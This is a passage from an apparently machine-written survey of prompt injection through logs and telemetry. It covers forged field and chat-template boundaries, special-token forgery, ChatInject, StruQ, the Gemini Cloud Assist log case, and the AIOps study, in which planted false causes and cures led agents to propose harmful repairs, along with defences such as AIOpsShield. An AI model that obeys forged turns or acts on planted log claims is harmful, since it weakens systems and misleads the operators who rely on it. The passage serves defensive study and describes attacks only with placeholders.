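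The parser finds three fields whatever the visitor wrote, because only an unescaped quotation mark can end a field and the visitor can't produce one. The model has no such rule and relies on what boundaries usually looked like in the many records, tags and headings it learned from. It therefore treats both the real boundary and the imitation as probable boundaries. The backslash makes the imitation less plausible, though a convincing heading after it can offset this. The model may still find the same three fields as the parser, but nothing in its design guarantees this.

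What escaping or filtering can achieve depends on which software, if any, gives a boundary its meaning.

| Level | Example of a boundary | Software that enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible formatting | A heading, a closing tag or a row of dashes | None |
| Data syntax | The end of a JSON field | A parser, if the record goes through one |
| Chat template | A special token that opens the user's turn | The tokenizer, which decides whether a piece of text can become a special token |

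### Headings and closing tags

Headings work by convention, so nobody can list every string that a model might treat as one. Escaping heading markers guarantees only that certain characters don't reach the model unchanged.

How much that helps is the subject of a test by Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*. Handlebars is a program that fills slots in a template, and many developers use it to build prompts. By default it escapes the characters that have a special function in web pages. These include angle brackets, but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs that mark headings. Rashidi placed injected instructions behind six styles of forged boundary, and behind none, and ran 5,760 trials on four models with escaping switched on and off. For GPT-4o mini, these are the rates at which the model dropped its task and printed the attacker's word:

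| Style of forged boundary | Without escaping | With escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Markers from Llama 3's template (angle brackets) | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags (angle brackets) | 94% | 75% |
| Markers from Llama 2's template (angle and square brackets) | 33% | 0% |
| Headings with hash signs | about 88% | about 88% |
| Speaker names followed by a colon | 100% | 100% |

Escaping made a difference only when the marker contained angle brackets, and even with escaping, 75% of the attacks with XML tags worked. The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini printed the word in over 90% of trials with or without escaping, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did.

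Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message, so the models read the markers from Llama's templates as plain text. A special token functions only in the model family that reserves it and is visible formatting to any other model.

Marking the data more conspicuously adds little protection. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues attacked a small Llama model with a false answer followed by a new instruction. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence and 85% of the time when the data was in quotation marks. *Spotlighting*, a more careful version of the same idea, also tells the model how to treat the marked text. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), some fixed attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time against it, but an attack that could adapt to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

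### The end of a field: Gemini Cloud Assist

Correct escaping guarantees that any program that parses a log record recovers exactly the fields the server wrote. Ordinary code can therefore delete the browser's name, or cut it to forty characters, without missing any of the visitor's text. The guarantee ends when the application turns the record back into text and puts it in a prompt, because no parser separates the fields before the text reaches the model.

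Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, was vulnerable to forged field boundaries. It explains log entries on request, and the security company Tenable noticed that it worked from the raw entries. In a test described in *The Trifecta* (2025), Tenable sent a web request to a mock victim's cloud program with injected text in the user agent header, and Google's logging service stored the request. The header began with characters that imitated the end of its own field, so that Gemini would not treat the rest as part of the log entry. When the mock victim asked for an explanation of the entry, the summary contained the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

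The victim could also trigger the attack by asking an ordinary question that led Gemini to read the logs, such as why an app was failing for some users. Users saw the injected text only if they opened "Additional prompt details". The attacker needed no account to send the request, and Tenable listed load balancers and several other public-facing Google services that log such requests.

Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from that month, rates the risk as medium and describes the fix, which was to stop rendering links in log summaries. An address that the model writes still appears, but as unclickable plain text. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* counts the flaw among those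 Google had "patched", which is accurate for the phishing link.

The fix works well against that link because deterministic code applies it whatever the model writes. But it affects only the last of the four steps an attack needs, when somebody acts on the output. A stranger's text can still enter the log, reach the model and change the summary. A summary without links can still call an intrusion harmless, or give an address that a trusting reader copies by hand. Tenable also described a more serious possible attack, which it did not demonstrate. Gemini had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources, so an attacker might have used injected text to make it search for badly configured ones and put the results in a link. With links switched off, the victim can't send the results out with a click, but Gemini could still run the search.

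### Special tokens in a stranger's text

Before a model reads text, a tokenizer converts it into numbers, one for each token. The special tokens that mark message boundaries have reserved numbers. Developers of open models publish the written form of each special token along with the chat template, since anyone who runs the model needs both. If that written form appears in a log entry, a tokenizer with default settings usually gives it the reserved number, so the model receives the same input as it would at a genuine boundary.

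Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state what a complete fix would have to achieve. Let *C* be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, and let *E*(*t*) be the numbers that the tokenizer produces from a text *t*. Outsiders cannot forge a boundary token if

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that they could write.

Yang and colleagues tested 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers, and every one failed with its default settings. The usual remedy is an option that breaks special tokens in content into ordinary pieces, but 56.6% still failed with it switched on. The option covers only tokens that the model's developer has declared special. Many developers leave out the ones that mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, which matter most to an agent that reads logs.

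The proposed remedy uses one tokenizer for the template and another for content, and the content tokenizer cannot produce a reserved number. Among 16,415 variations on special tokens, 27.3% produced a reserved number by default, 5.1% with the usual option and none with the new method. The zero follows from the design, so it doesn't depend on having tried enough variations. Complete guarantees are rare in the study of prompt injection, but this one covers only the reserved numbers, not how the model will react to text that merely looks like a boundary.

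Deleting the markers from content is simpler but destroys information. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in short transcripts, some of which resembled an AI service's audit log. Models answered correctly 2.2% of the time when a filter had deleted the markers and 59.9% with the separate tokenizer. The deleted marker could be a security team's best evidence of an attempted injection.

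### ChatInject and structural template injection

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), which made forged templates prominent, used two benchmarks to compare two versions of the same malicious instruction inside a tool result, one in plain text and one formatted as messages in the target model's own chat template. InjecAgent gives an agent a single poisoned tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo has the agent carry out whole tasks, such as booking travel or making payments. Averaged over six open models, the forged template raised the success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. A longer version, which forged a whole conversation before the request, reached 52.33% on InjecAgent.

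The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from zero to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's result to its template, which has only weak markers between roles. If they are right, the clear markers that help a model keep roles apart also make forged messages more effective.

Developers of closed models keep their templates secret, but templates borrowed from open models often worked on closed models too. Agents built on GPT-4o followed the injected instruction in 6.4% of AgentDojo trials when it was plain text and in 40.1% when it was in the template of OpenAI's open model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, most borrowed templates did worse on AgentDojo than plain text.

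Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, automated the search for template-like text that works on closed models. Their attacker can query the model and place text where an agent will retrieve it, but doesn't know the model's parameters or template. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 79.76% of the time on average, compared with 39.86% for a plain-language injection and 38.46% for ChatInject. When the application marked off the data and told GPT-4.1 to treat it as passive content, the attack succeeded 76.62% of the time on the benchmark's hardest set of tasks. With a filter that removed tags, the success rate on those tasks was 50.00% for the smaller Qwen-Flash. A detector was much better at stopping the attack but also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

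Deng and colleagues then tried the attack on 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. In one case, text in the comments under a public web page gave the attacker control of a cloud desktop when an agent summarised the page. One agent may have several vulnerabilities, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed, so these figures don't imply a 7% success rate. The results do show that the weakness exists in products as well as on benchmarks.

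Newer models were not reliably safer in these tests. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o, and Deng and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at following structured instructions is also more likely to follow forged ones. Neither study covers the several generations of models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

### The token or its appearance

A forged marker is text that imitates a real one, and some tokenizers convert it to the real marker's reserved token ID. Blocking that conversion helps only to the extent that the model relies on the token ID, rather than the text, to recognize a marker.

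Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by splitting the markers into single characters, which kept the text the same but removed the reserved numbers. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on the text looking like a tag.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, repeated the comparison on four model families and reached a different answer. Splitting a marker also makes the input longer, which might affect the model by itself. They therefore added the same number of tokens to the other version by splitting ordinary words, and compared success rates on InjecAgent for attacks that called a harmful tool:

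| Model | Reserved number kept | Same text, ordinary tokens | Instruction without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On three of the four families, most of the attack's strength came from the reserved number. The exception was Qwen3-8B, the model Deng and colleagues had used. Even there, the gap grew from 8 to 50 points when Zhan and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before it acted. Qwen3-8B seems to have needed its reasoning to work out from the text alone that a new turn was supposed to have begun.

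Zhan and colleagues also explain the earlier null result. Deng and colleagues had selected cases in which the attack worked and measured a probability that was already close to 100%, so it had little room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues measured their own Qwen3-8B data the same way, they too found almost no change.

Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in text that a model had to classify or answer questions about. Averaged over five models, the instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time with no marker, 92.8% with a forged user turn in ordinary tokens and 99.9% with the reserved numbers. The marker's appearance added 30 points and the reserved numbers only 7, but the numbers could not have added much more because the rate was already close to 100%. In a second test, Yang and colleagues made the attack harder by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the user's message as data. On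 Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction then succeeded 4.1% of the time with no marker, 50.0% with a forged turn in ordinary tokens and 98.3% with the reserved numbers. Here the reserved numbers added 48 points, close to the 58 that Zhan and colleagues found for the same model.

The studies suggest that a poorly defended model will follow instructions in almost anything that looks like a new turn, so using the reserved token adds little. If a model has some resistance to plain-text markers, the reserved token can overcome it. Zhan and colleagues attribute this effect to training, where these tokens appear only at genuine boundaries. In all three pairs of models they compared, the version trained to follow instructions responded more strongly to the reserved token than the version without that training.

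Blocking the reserved numbers is therefore worthwhile, but misspelled markers can still work. In the undefended setting of Yang and colleagues, these markers succeeded 93.0% of the time, although no tokenizer would convert them to reserved numbers. Zhan and colleagues let an attacker try over a hundred substitute spellings against a tokenizer that blocked all reserved numbers, and the best one came within 2 to 12 points of the original attack. Blocking can also make an attack more successful. A forged system message succeeded 46.9% of the time with reserved numbers and 68.0% without them, perhaps because the instruction then stayed inside the user's turn, where requests normally appear.

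All these measurements come from open models whose operators control the tokenizer. A company that uses a closed model through the provider's interface depends on the provider to keep special tokens out of content, and usually can't check whether the provider does.

### StruQ: reserved delimiters and a trained model

If a model treats text that only resembles a boundary marker as a real one, blocking the real markers isn't enough, and the model must also be trained to ignore imitations. StruQ, which Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published before ChatInject, does both.

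StruQ aims to keep the developer's instruction and the data in separate channels, as a parameterised query does. Chen and colleagues compare mixing the two to the design of early payphones, which sent control signals as tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could use a toy whistle to phone for free.

The separation has three parts:

- **Reserved delimiters.** New special tokens mark the start of the instruction, the data and the answer.
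- **A filter.** Ordinary code removes the written forms of these tokens from the data, and repeats the search until none remain, in case a deletion creates a new one.
- **Training.** The model practises on examples in which the right answer always follows the instruction section alone. Half of the examples are clean. Most of the others contain a second instruction in the data, either by itself or after a false answer and false delimiters.

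The second instruction comes from the same collection of tasks as the genuine ones, so the model can't learn to recognise it by its content and has to rely on its position.

Chen and colleagues applied this to two small open models. They counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction to print a particular word.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
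|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| False answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| False answer with near-miss delimiters (best variant) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text that another model revised repeatedly | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's parameters | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The near-miss result is the most relevant to section markers. The filter catches only some of these imitations, and training stopped almost all of the rest. In contrast, misspelled markers worked very well on the models Yang and colleagues tested without this training. Training also seems to matter more than the reserved tokens. When Chen and colleagues kept the filter and the training but replaced the reserved tokens with ordinary hash signs and words, the best attack with real or near-miss delimiters still succeeded only 1% of the time.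 The reserved tokens mainly improved the quality of the answers.

StruQ suits programs that send a fixed instruction and some data, as most log analysis programs do. It doesn't suit open conversation, because users would have to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

### Later tests of StruQ

The last two rows of the StruQ table showed that attackers do much better when they adapt their text to the model than when they use a fixed text. Later work has mostly widened that gap. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which shares a co-author, Chawin Sitawarin, with StruQ, trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success against StruQ. The attacking model succeeded in every case tested, and most of its attempts imitated a system message in plain words. The StruQ model obeyed these imitations even though the boundary tokens were intact.

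*OET* (2025), a toolkit for testing such defences, reports more mixed results. Attack texts optimised in advance never succeeded against StruQ on six sets of questions, but succeeded 28% of the time on a set about finance. On a set of trivia questions, they worked better against StruQ than against the undefended model. StruQ's protection may therefore depend on how closely the task resembles its training.

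The same group followed StruQ with SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer the right answer over the one the attacker wants. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes StruQ as significantly weaker than SecAlign. With full access to the models' parameters, the paper's attack still broke SecAlign in 75% of 40 test cases on a Mistral model and in up to 57.5% on Llama-3.

Researchers also disagree about how much StruQ reduces the quality of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues found almost no loss. A judge compared both models' answers with those of an older reference model, and preferred the defended model's about as often as the undefended model's. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, object that two models can score equally well on this measure and both be poor. They tested accuracy on tasks with known answers and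 report substantial losses. Some of the loss may come from the small instruction dataset that Chen and colleagues used for both models, and a developer with better data could avoid that part.

The risk that the stronger attacks pose to logs depends on what the attacker can see. In StruQ's own tests, the optimised attack queried the model about 256,000 times for each text, and the version that used another model needed about 100 queries. An outsider who writes to a company's log rarely sees the analysing model's output, so they can't use it to refine a text. But if the company uses an open model, the outsider can download the same one and refine the text on their own copy.

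Changing the model's architecture may separate instructions from data more firmly than delimiters do. Yang and colleagues tested a released model built with ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the network. Forged turns, forged system messages and look-alike markers each succeeded in at most 0.3% of trials. Accuracy on harmless inputs was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary version. However, these were fixed attacks, and StruQ had also stopped attacks of this kind almost completely in its first tests.

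## False evidence that contains no instruction

Suppose that a model kept instructions and data perfectly apart, as StruQ and ASIDE aim to do. It would ignore every order in a log, but it would still have to believe some of what the log reports, because a diagnosis is a conclusion drawn from records. An outsider can exploit this by planting a false report that names a cause and a cure:

```
WARNING accounts: no such user "[claim that an outdated
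  component is causing the errors; statement that PACKAGE
  cures them]"
```

An agent that believes the claim will recommend PACKAGE, which the attacker controls or knows how to break into. Nobody has changed the agent's task, and its reasoning may be sound apart from the false premise.

### The AIOps study

The main test of such reports is in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security Symposium paper first released as a preprint in August 2025. AIOps means AI for IT operations. The study's attacker can use the public side of a web application but has no special access and doesn't know which model or agent the operator runs. The application must have an operations agent, and its telemetry must repeat some of what visitors send. The attacker wants the agent to choose a repair that weakens the system. A person may have to approve the repair,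 so it must also look like one an engineer might choose.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on the two best agents in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs realistic applications in isolation. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash also supervises the workflow and learns from past failures. Both could read all the telemetry and run shell commands. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of two agents, two models, three applications and three harmful repairs five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs.

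| Factor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable software version 93%, untrusted package source 88%, weaker configuration 88% |

A run counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 runs by hand. The paper's figures for the hotel application disagree slightly: the failure analysis lists 13 failed runs, but the 82% success rate implies 11.

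That application was the hardest to attack because it recorded outsiders' text only inside web addresses, where encoding garbled it. The attack usually worked on the shop, even though the shop had far more telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence and a hundred of the attacker's requests produced only about 5.5 planted entries. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that the planted entries made no sense. The study covers no later models.

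The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned, and cited it as part of the cause. A person reviewing that diagnosis would see a false conclusion alongside a correct detail that outsiders don't normally know.

The applications had no real fault during these tests, and the errors came from the attacker's own traffic. The only alternative to the planted cause was therefore the correct answer, that somebody was sending bad requests. A genuine incident would also produce evidence of a real fault, and the study doesn't show how often an agent would choose a false cause over a true one. However, the attack doesn't depend on an alert. It worked in 11 of 15 runs when Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the applications without one.

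### An explanation works where an order fails

Pasquini and colleagues also placed ten stock prompt-injection openings, such as *[order to disregard earlier instructions]*, before a harmful repair. They tested these on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, the combination most favourable to the attacker, and every attempt failed. The agent recognised malicious activity and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of runs, and ignored the text in 42.9%. GPT-4o could evidently resist a crude order in a log and still accept a false explanation.

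But the study does not separate the effect of false evidence from the effect of instructions. In the paper's printed example, the false cause is a statement, but the cure is worded as a command, much like the repair advice in LogJack. The researchers did not test the cure on its own, so the results can't show how much the false cause contributed. Many of the stock openings were also stories meant for chatbots, which would look odd in any log.

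*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three planted compliance warnings that differed mainly in wording. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was working on a simulated software operations job. When one warning told it to update a database, Sonnet checked four sources, found no support and left the database alone. Another told it to update an incident log, and Sonnet labelled the text a prompt injection, though it repeated the planted value in its explanation. The third only stated that an identifier didn't match the live system. Sonnet believed it and reported the false mismatch to a vice-president as a serious obstacle.

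Wei and colleagues conclude that commands trigger the model's defences and statements bypass them. Three cases are weak evidence for this, and the warnings differed in more than grammar. Obeying the commands meant changing a record, whereas the statement did harm as soon as Sonnet repeated it.

False statements also fail in some settings. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which planted comments claimed that someone had already audited the code. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models, possibly because the models could examine the code itself.

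### Why "reward hacking"

Reward hacking is the tendency of an AI system to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how they measure success. An operations agent's objective is to find the cause of a problem and a repair for it. An attacker can plant a log entry that supplies both, which lets the agent finish with little effort. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the attacker created the shortcut on purpose.

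The term implies more about the agent's motives than the experiments establish. They recorded whether agents adopted the planted repair, and the result would be the same whether an agent carefully weighed the false entry and believed it or just took an easy answer. The difference matters for prevention because rewarding thorough investigation might reduce laziness, but an agent that is already diligent needs more reliable evidence.

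### Detectors that missed the attack

The researchers tested three detectors on the planted texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a language model trained for this purpose, caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless lines.

Shah's detectors missed planted commands in whole log records, possibly because the input was too long. In the AIOps study, each detector saw one line at a time, so length is an unlikely explanation for the misses there. Cutting logs into small pieces therefore probably won't solve the problem.

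DataSentinel's method suggests a better explanation. According to Breitinger and colleagues, the detector plants its own instruction and raises an alarm if the input diverts the model from it. Text that only makes a false claim contains no competing instruction, so nothing sets off the alarm.

### AIOpsShield, step by step

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, finds every place in the telemetry where outsiders' words can appear and replaces those words before the agent reads them. It doesn't try to judge whether the text is malicious.

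1. Before the agent goes into service, a program explores the application's public pages and interfaces and submits a unique, harmless marker in each field it can fill.
2. The program collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider's text could appear too.
3. For each type of record that contains the marker, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts, and gives each part a name. Ordinary code does this for strictly structured data such as JSON. The parts that held the marker count as untrusted.
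4. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield intercepts it and compares each record with the patterns.
5. It replaces every untrusted value with a label and passes the result to the agent.

In the earlier login example, the change would look like this:

```
Before: username="[false cause and harmful cure]",
        source=203.0.113.24, client="ExampleBrowser/4.1"
After:  username="Username#12",
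        source=203.0.113.24, client="Client#7"
```

The address stays because a visitor can't write text in it. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username failed forty times. The original record stays in storage, where a person can read it.

The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This result is more robust than a detector's score because replacing a field works the same way whatever the attacker writes in it.

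AIOpsShield does depend on finding all the fields. The operator has an advantage because they can read the source code and an attacker usually can't. But a language model writes many of the patterns, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them. A new release of the application can also add or change log messages, so the operator would presumably have to repeat the setup. AIOpsShield doesn't protect against false text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

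### The cost to ordinary diagnosis

To test whether AIOpsShield makes an agent worse at its normal work, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

But the tasks were poorly suited to revealing a loss. All twelve came from two faults, a missing database account and a wrong network port, and neither depends on anything a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time under both conditions, so those tasks couldn't show any harm from AIOpsShield. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the method blocked the attacks "without hurting normal performance", which is true of these two faults but untested for most others.

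AIOpsShield relies on the assumptions that an operator can list in advance every kind of record an application produces, that each record has a structure a program can parse, and that outsiders' text adds little to a diagnosis. The third is the most doubtful. Suppose a website crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. An engineer who sees the raw names may quickly spot the pattern, but placeholders such as Username#12, Username#31 and Username#40 would hide it from an agent.

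In *Did We Miss Something Important?*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people at Microsoft how much the variable parts of log messages help. Averaged over ten categories, only 12.7% of answers rated them as usually unimportant. Most variables come from the system, and AIOpsShield would leave those unchanged. But a visitor can often choose the names of objects and locations such as web addresses, which 59.1% and 50.0% of respondents, respectively, called usually important.

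Error trackers such as Sentry are harder still, because an outsider can write the whole error message as well as the values in it. If AIOpsShield replaced all of that text, the agent would still receive an error report, but with little information about what had failed. If it left the message unchanged, the false report would reach the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work in security operations centres (SOCs) too. The defence may not work there, because a SOC often needs the attacker's exact words. In a criminal investigation, nearly everything on a seized device may come from the suspect, and the examiner has to read it.

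### Injection or deception

Researchers disagree about whether false evidence that contains no instruction is prompt injection. One side defines injection by an instruction that crosses a boundary. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) requires that the model treat an attacker's text as "a high-authority instruction", and the nine dimensions in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) all describe an injected instruction and its effects. Pasquini and colleagues define prompt injection much as Liu and colleagues do, and distinguish their own attack from it. Schneier (2025) calls their attack an "input integrity attack" in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, a blog post on the preprint.

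Others count as prompt injection any attack in which an outsider steers the model through what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The request is open and ordinary, but the claim of approval may be false. The paper therefore treats injection as an attacker misrepresenting the context, by misstating who is asking or what somebody has authorised.

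OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack in terms of "malicious instructions", but one of its examples is an email containing "misinformation that tricks the model" into sharing bank statements.

Four cases show where the two definitions part:

| Case | Defined by an instruction | Defined by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Forged alert | Depends on how the system uses alerts | Injection |
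| True but selective log | Not injection | Injection, if leaving records out counts as steering |
| Decoy that wastes an analyst's time | Not injection | Injection |
| False record that would also fool a competent human | Not injection | Injection |

A forged alert is worded as a statement, but it can set the agent a task, because in many operations systems an alert starts the agent's work and is the first thing it reads. If the agent finds the same alert among other records, the alert is only a false claim. Breitinger and colleagues accept that whether a text counts as a claim or an instruction can depend on the reader. A person would take a note that "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might take it as an order to skip the file. They conclude that a defender can't tell from the text alone which it will be, which makes the instruction definition hard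 to apply before the damage is done.

**A true but selective log.** An intruder who already controls part of a machine can suppress some records and leave the rest accurate. *HunterAgent* (2026), which presents a system for reconstructing attacks from logs, compared this with forgery. Adding false network records amounting to 5% of the total lowered the share of the system's findings that were correct from 90.4% to 81.7%, but hardly changed the share of the attack it recovered. Suppressing 10% of one type of record lowered the share recovered from 81.5% to 76.9%, with a smaller loss of correctness.

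Missing records add no false text to the context window, so it's a stretch to call this prompt injection. The same harm can occur without an attacker. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate intrusions, limiting agents to logs from individual computers lowered total coverage by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the attack steps that agents had previously documented were no longer adequately supported, even though the remaining logs still contained evidence for them.

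An intruder can create a decoy by setting off alarms in one place to draw attention away from another. The events are real, the log is accurate and the agent is right to investigate. Names alone can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when models raised false alarms on harmless logs, they often relied on names that looked suspicious. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, "the most damning evidence" in one case was a scheduled task called clear_logs. An outsider who can choose a name could presumably cause such mistakes on purpose. Security teams that set traps give intruders more opportunity to do this, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), because an intruder who touches a trap chooses some of the text that the system logs.

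A well-forged timestamp would fool a competent human as well as a model if they had no other source for the time. Under the steering definition, the timestamp is prompt injection when a model reads it, but investigators would call it fabricated evidence if a person had read it. Training the model to resist instructions wouldn't help.

It is less clear whether the AIOps texts would fool a person. Pasquini and colleagues admit that the entries looked broken and that such advice has no legitimate place in a log. A careful engineer who opened the record would probably wonder why a username contained text about server software, but the study didn't test any engineers.

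A person and a model may also have different ways to check evidence. Breitinger and colleagues planted a note on a disk image that claimed two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses. Gemma 4 12B then reported to the examiner that the case contained no pictures classified as rhinos. The examiner could have opened the photographs, but the model's tools returned every file as text. This was a single run, and the note also contained an order to disregard the original label.

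The instruction definition is more useful for choosing a defence, because it identifies the attacks that separating or detecting instructions could stop. The steering definition gives an operator a fuller list of what can go wrong, but it also includes ordinary deceit. People get confused when they treat a product's score against injected instructions as a measure of its resistance to everything an outsider might write.

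### Defences that look for instructions

Several recent defences let false evidence through by design. *CommandSans* (2025) removes text that gives instructions to an AI. *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions to remove commands and false urgency but keeps their factual content. *CausalArmor* (2026) cleans suspicious passages so that "factual data remains intact". The rewriting step in *AttriGuard* (2026) turns commands into neutral description and forbids any change to names, numbers, dates or IDs.

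Keeping the facts when cleaning the text makes sense if they are true, because the agent needs them. If the attack consists of a false fact, the cleaned text may be more convincing than the original. For example, a crude order to install PACKAGE would become a calm statement that PACKAGE fixes the fault, which is close to the text that worked on GPT-4o.

Training against injected instructions has a similar gap. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it trained with SecAlign. The user had asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should have sent no replies. When an email claimed prior authorisation, the ordinary model replied 54.0% of the time and the SecAlign version 88.2%. Removing the claim lowered those rates by only about four percentage points, so most of the failures didn't depend on it. But the training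 hadn't taught the model to check what the user had allowed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising the more developed attacks to detecting "a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* bases an informal impossibility argument on this difficulty. An agent can't tell whether a claim is true if it can't verify it, so a rule that rejects unverifiable claims will also block legitimate requests.

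The argument is strongest for approvals, because the only evidence of an approval may be someone's statement that it was given. Technical causes are often easier to test. To check whether an outdated component is producing errors, an agent can try to reproduce them on a copy of the system, or look for the same errors before the component was installed. Such a test is useful only if the attacker can't influence the result. A log entry, a trace and a rise in an error count may all come from the same visitor's request, in which case their agreement is almost no additional evidence.

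## How often the attacks work and what they change

The AIOps study counted an attack as successful when the agent proposed the attacker's repair, while Shah's LogJack required a model to run the planted command. Both report attack success rates, although a proposed repair is only a bad suggestion and an executed command could be the start of a break-in. Injected text can affect an analysing model's output in four ways, which differ in how close they come to real damage.

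| Effect | Example | What must still happen before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The model labels the record of an attack "harmless" | Nobody else examines the alert |
| Misleading summary | The summary omits the attack or makes it sound routine | An analyst relies on the summary |
| Bad advice | The model recommends no action, or a repair that weakens the system | A person or program follows the advice |
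| Unauthorised action | The agent runs a command or changes a setting that its owner did not ask for | Usually nothing |

Two of the effects in Seymour's poster on SOC agents are harder to classify. One is a decoy investigation, which starts when the agent wrongly judges harmless activity to be suspicious. The other is an agent reaching no conclusion, which a study that counts only false conclusions would miss.

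### Why rates for different effects are not comparable

Attacks that change a summary are harder to score than attacks that change a verdict. A program can check a one-word verdict against the right answer, but a summary has no single right wording, so somebody has to decide whether "some unusual requests" fairly describes a break-in attempt. For actions, the success rate depends on which commands count. In LogJack, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0% if only exact copies of the planted command count and 19.4% if any dangerous command does.

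The attacks also differ in how much their effects depend on what people do. Suppose that injected text corrupts 96% of summaries, but analysts check nine in ten summaries against the original records. About 9.6% of the attacks then mislead somebody. If an agent acts without approval, just as many attacks would get through at a success rate of only 9.6%, and the agent's mistakes may be harder to undo.

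Even within one study, the same text can have very different effects depending on what the model has to produce. The clearest measurements come from a small experiment on an old model.

### The Watchtower study

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026 by Rohan Pandey of the cloud company DigitalOcean and Archit Bhujang of Arizona State University, measured the first three effects on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The model had no tools, so it could not take unauthorised actions.

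A program generated 200 log records for each task. Eighty were harmless and 120 recorded an attack, such as a malicious database command in a web address, a burst of logins with stolen passwords, or data smuggled out through DNS queries. Pandey and Bhujang then added a prompt injection to one randomly chosen field of each malicious record. In this design, the attacker can send traffic to a public service but has no account and does not know the wording of the defender's prompt.

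The injected texts came in four classes:

| Class in the study | Placeholder | Pretence |
|---|---|---|
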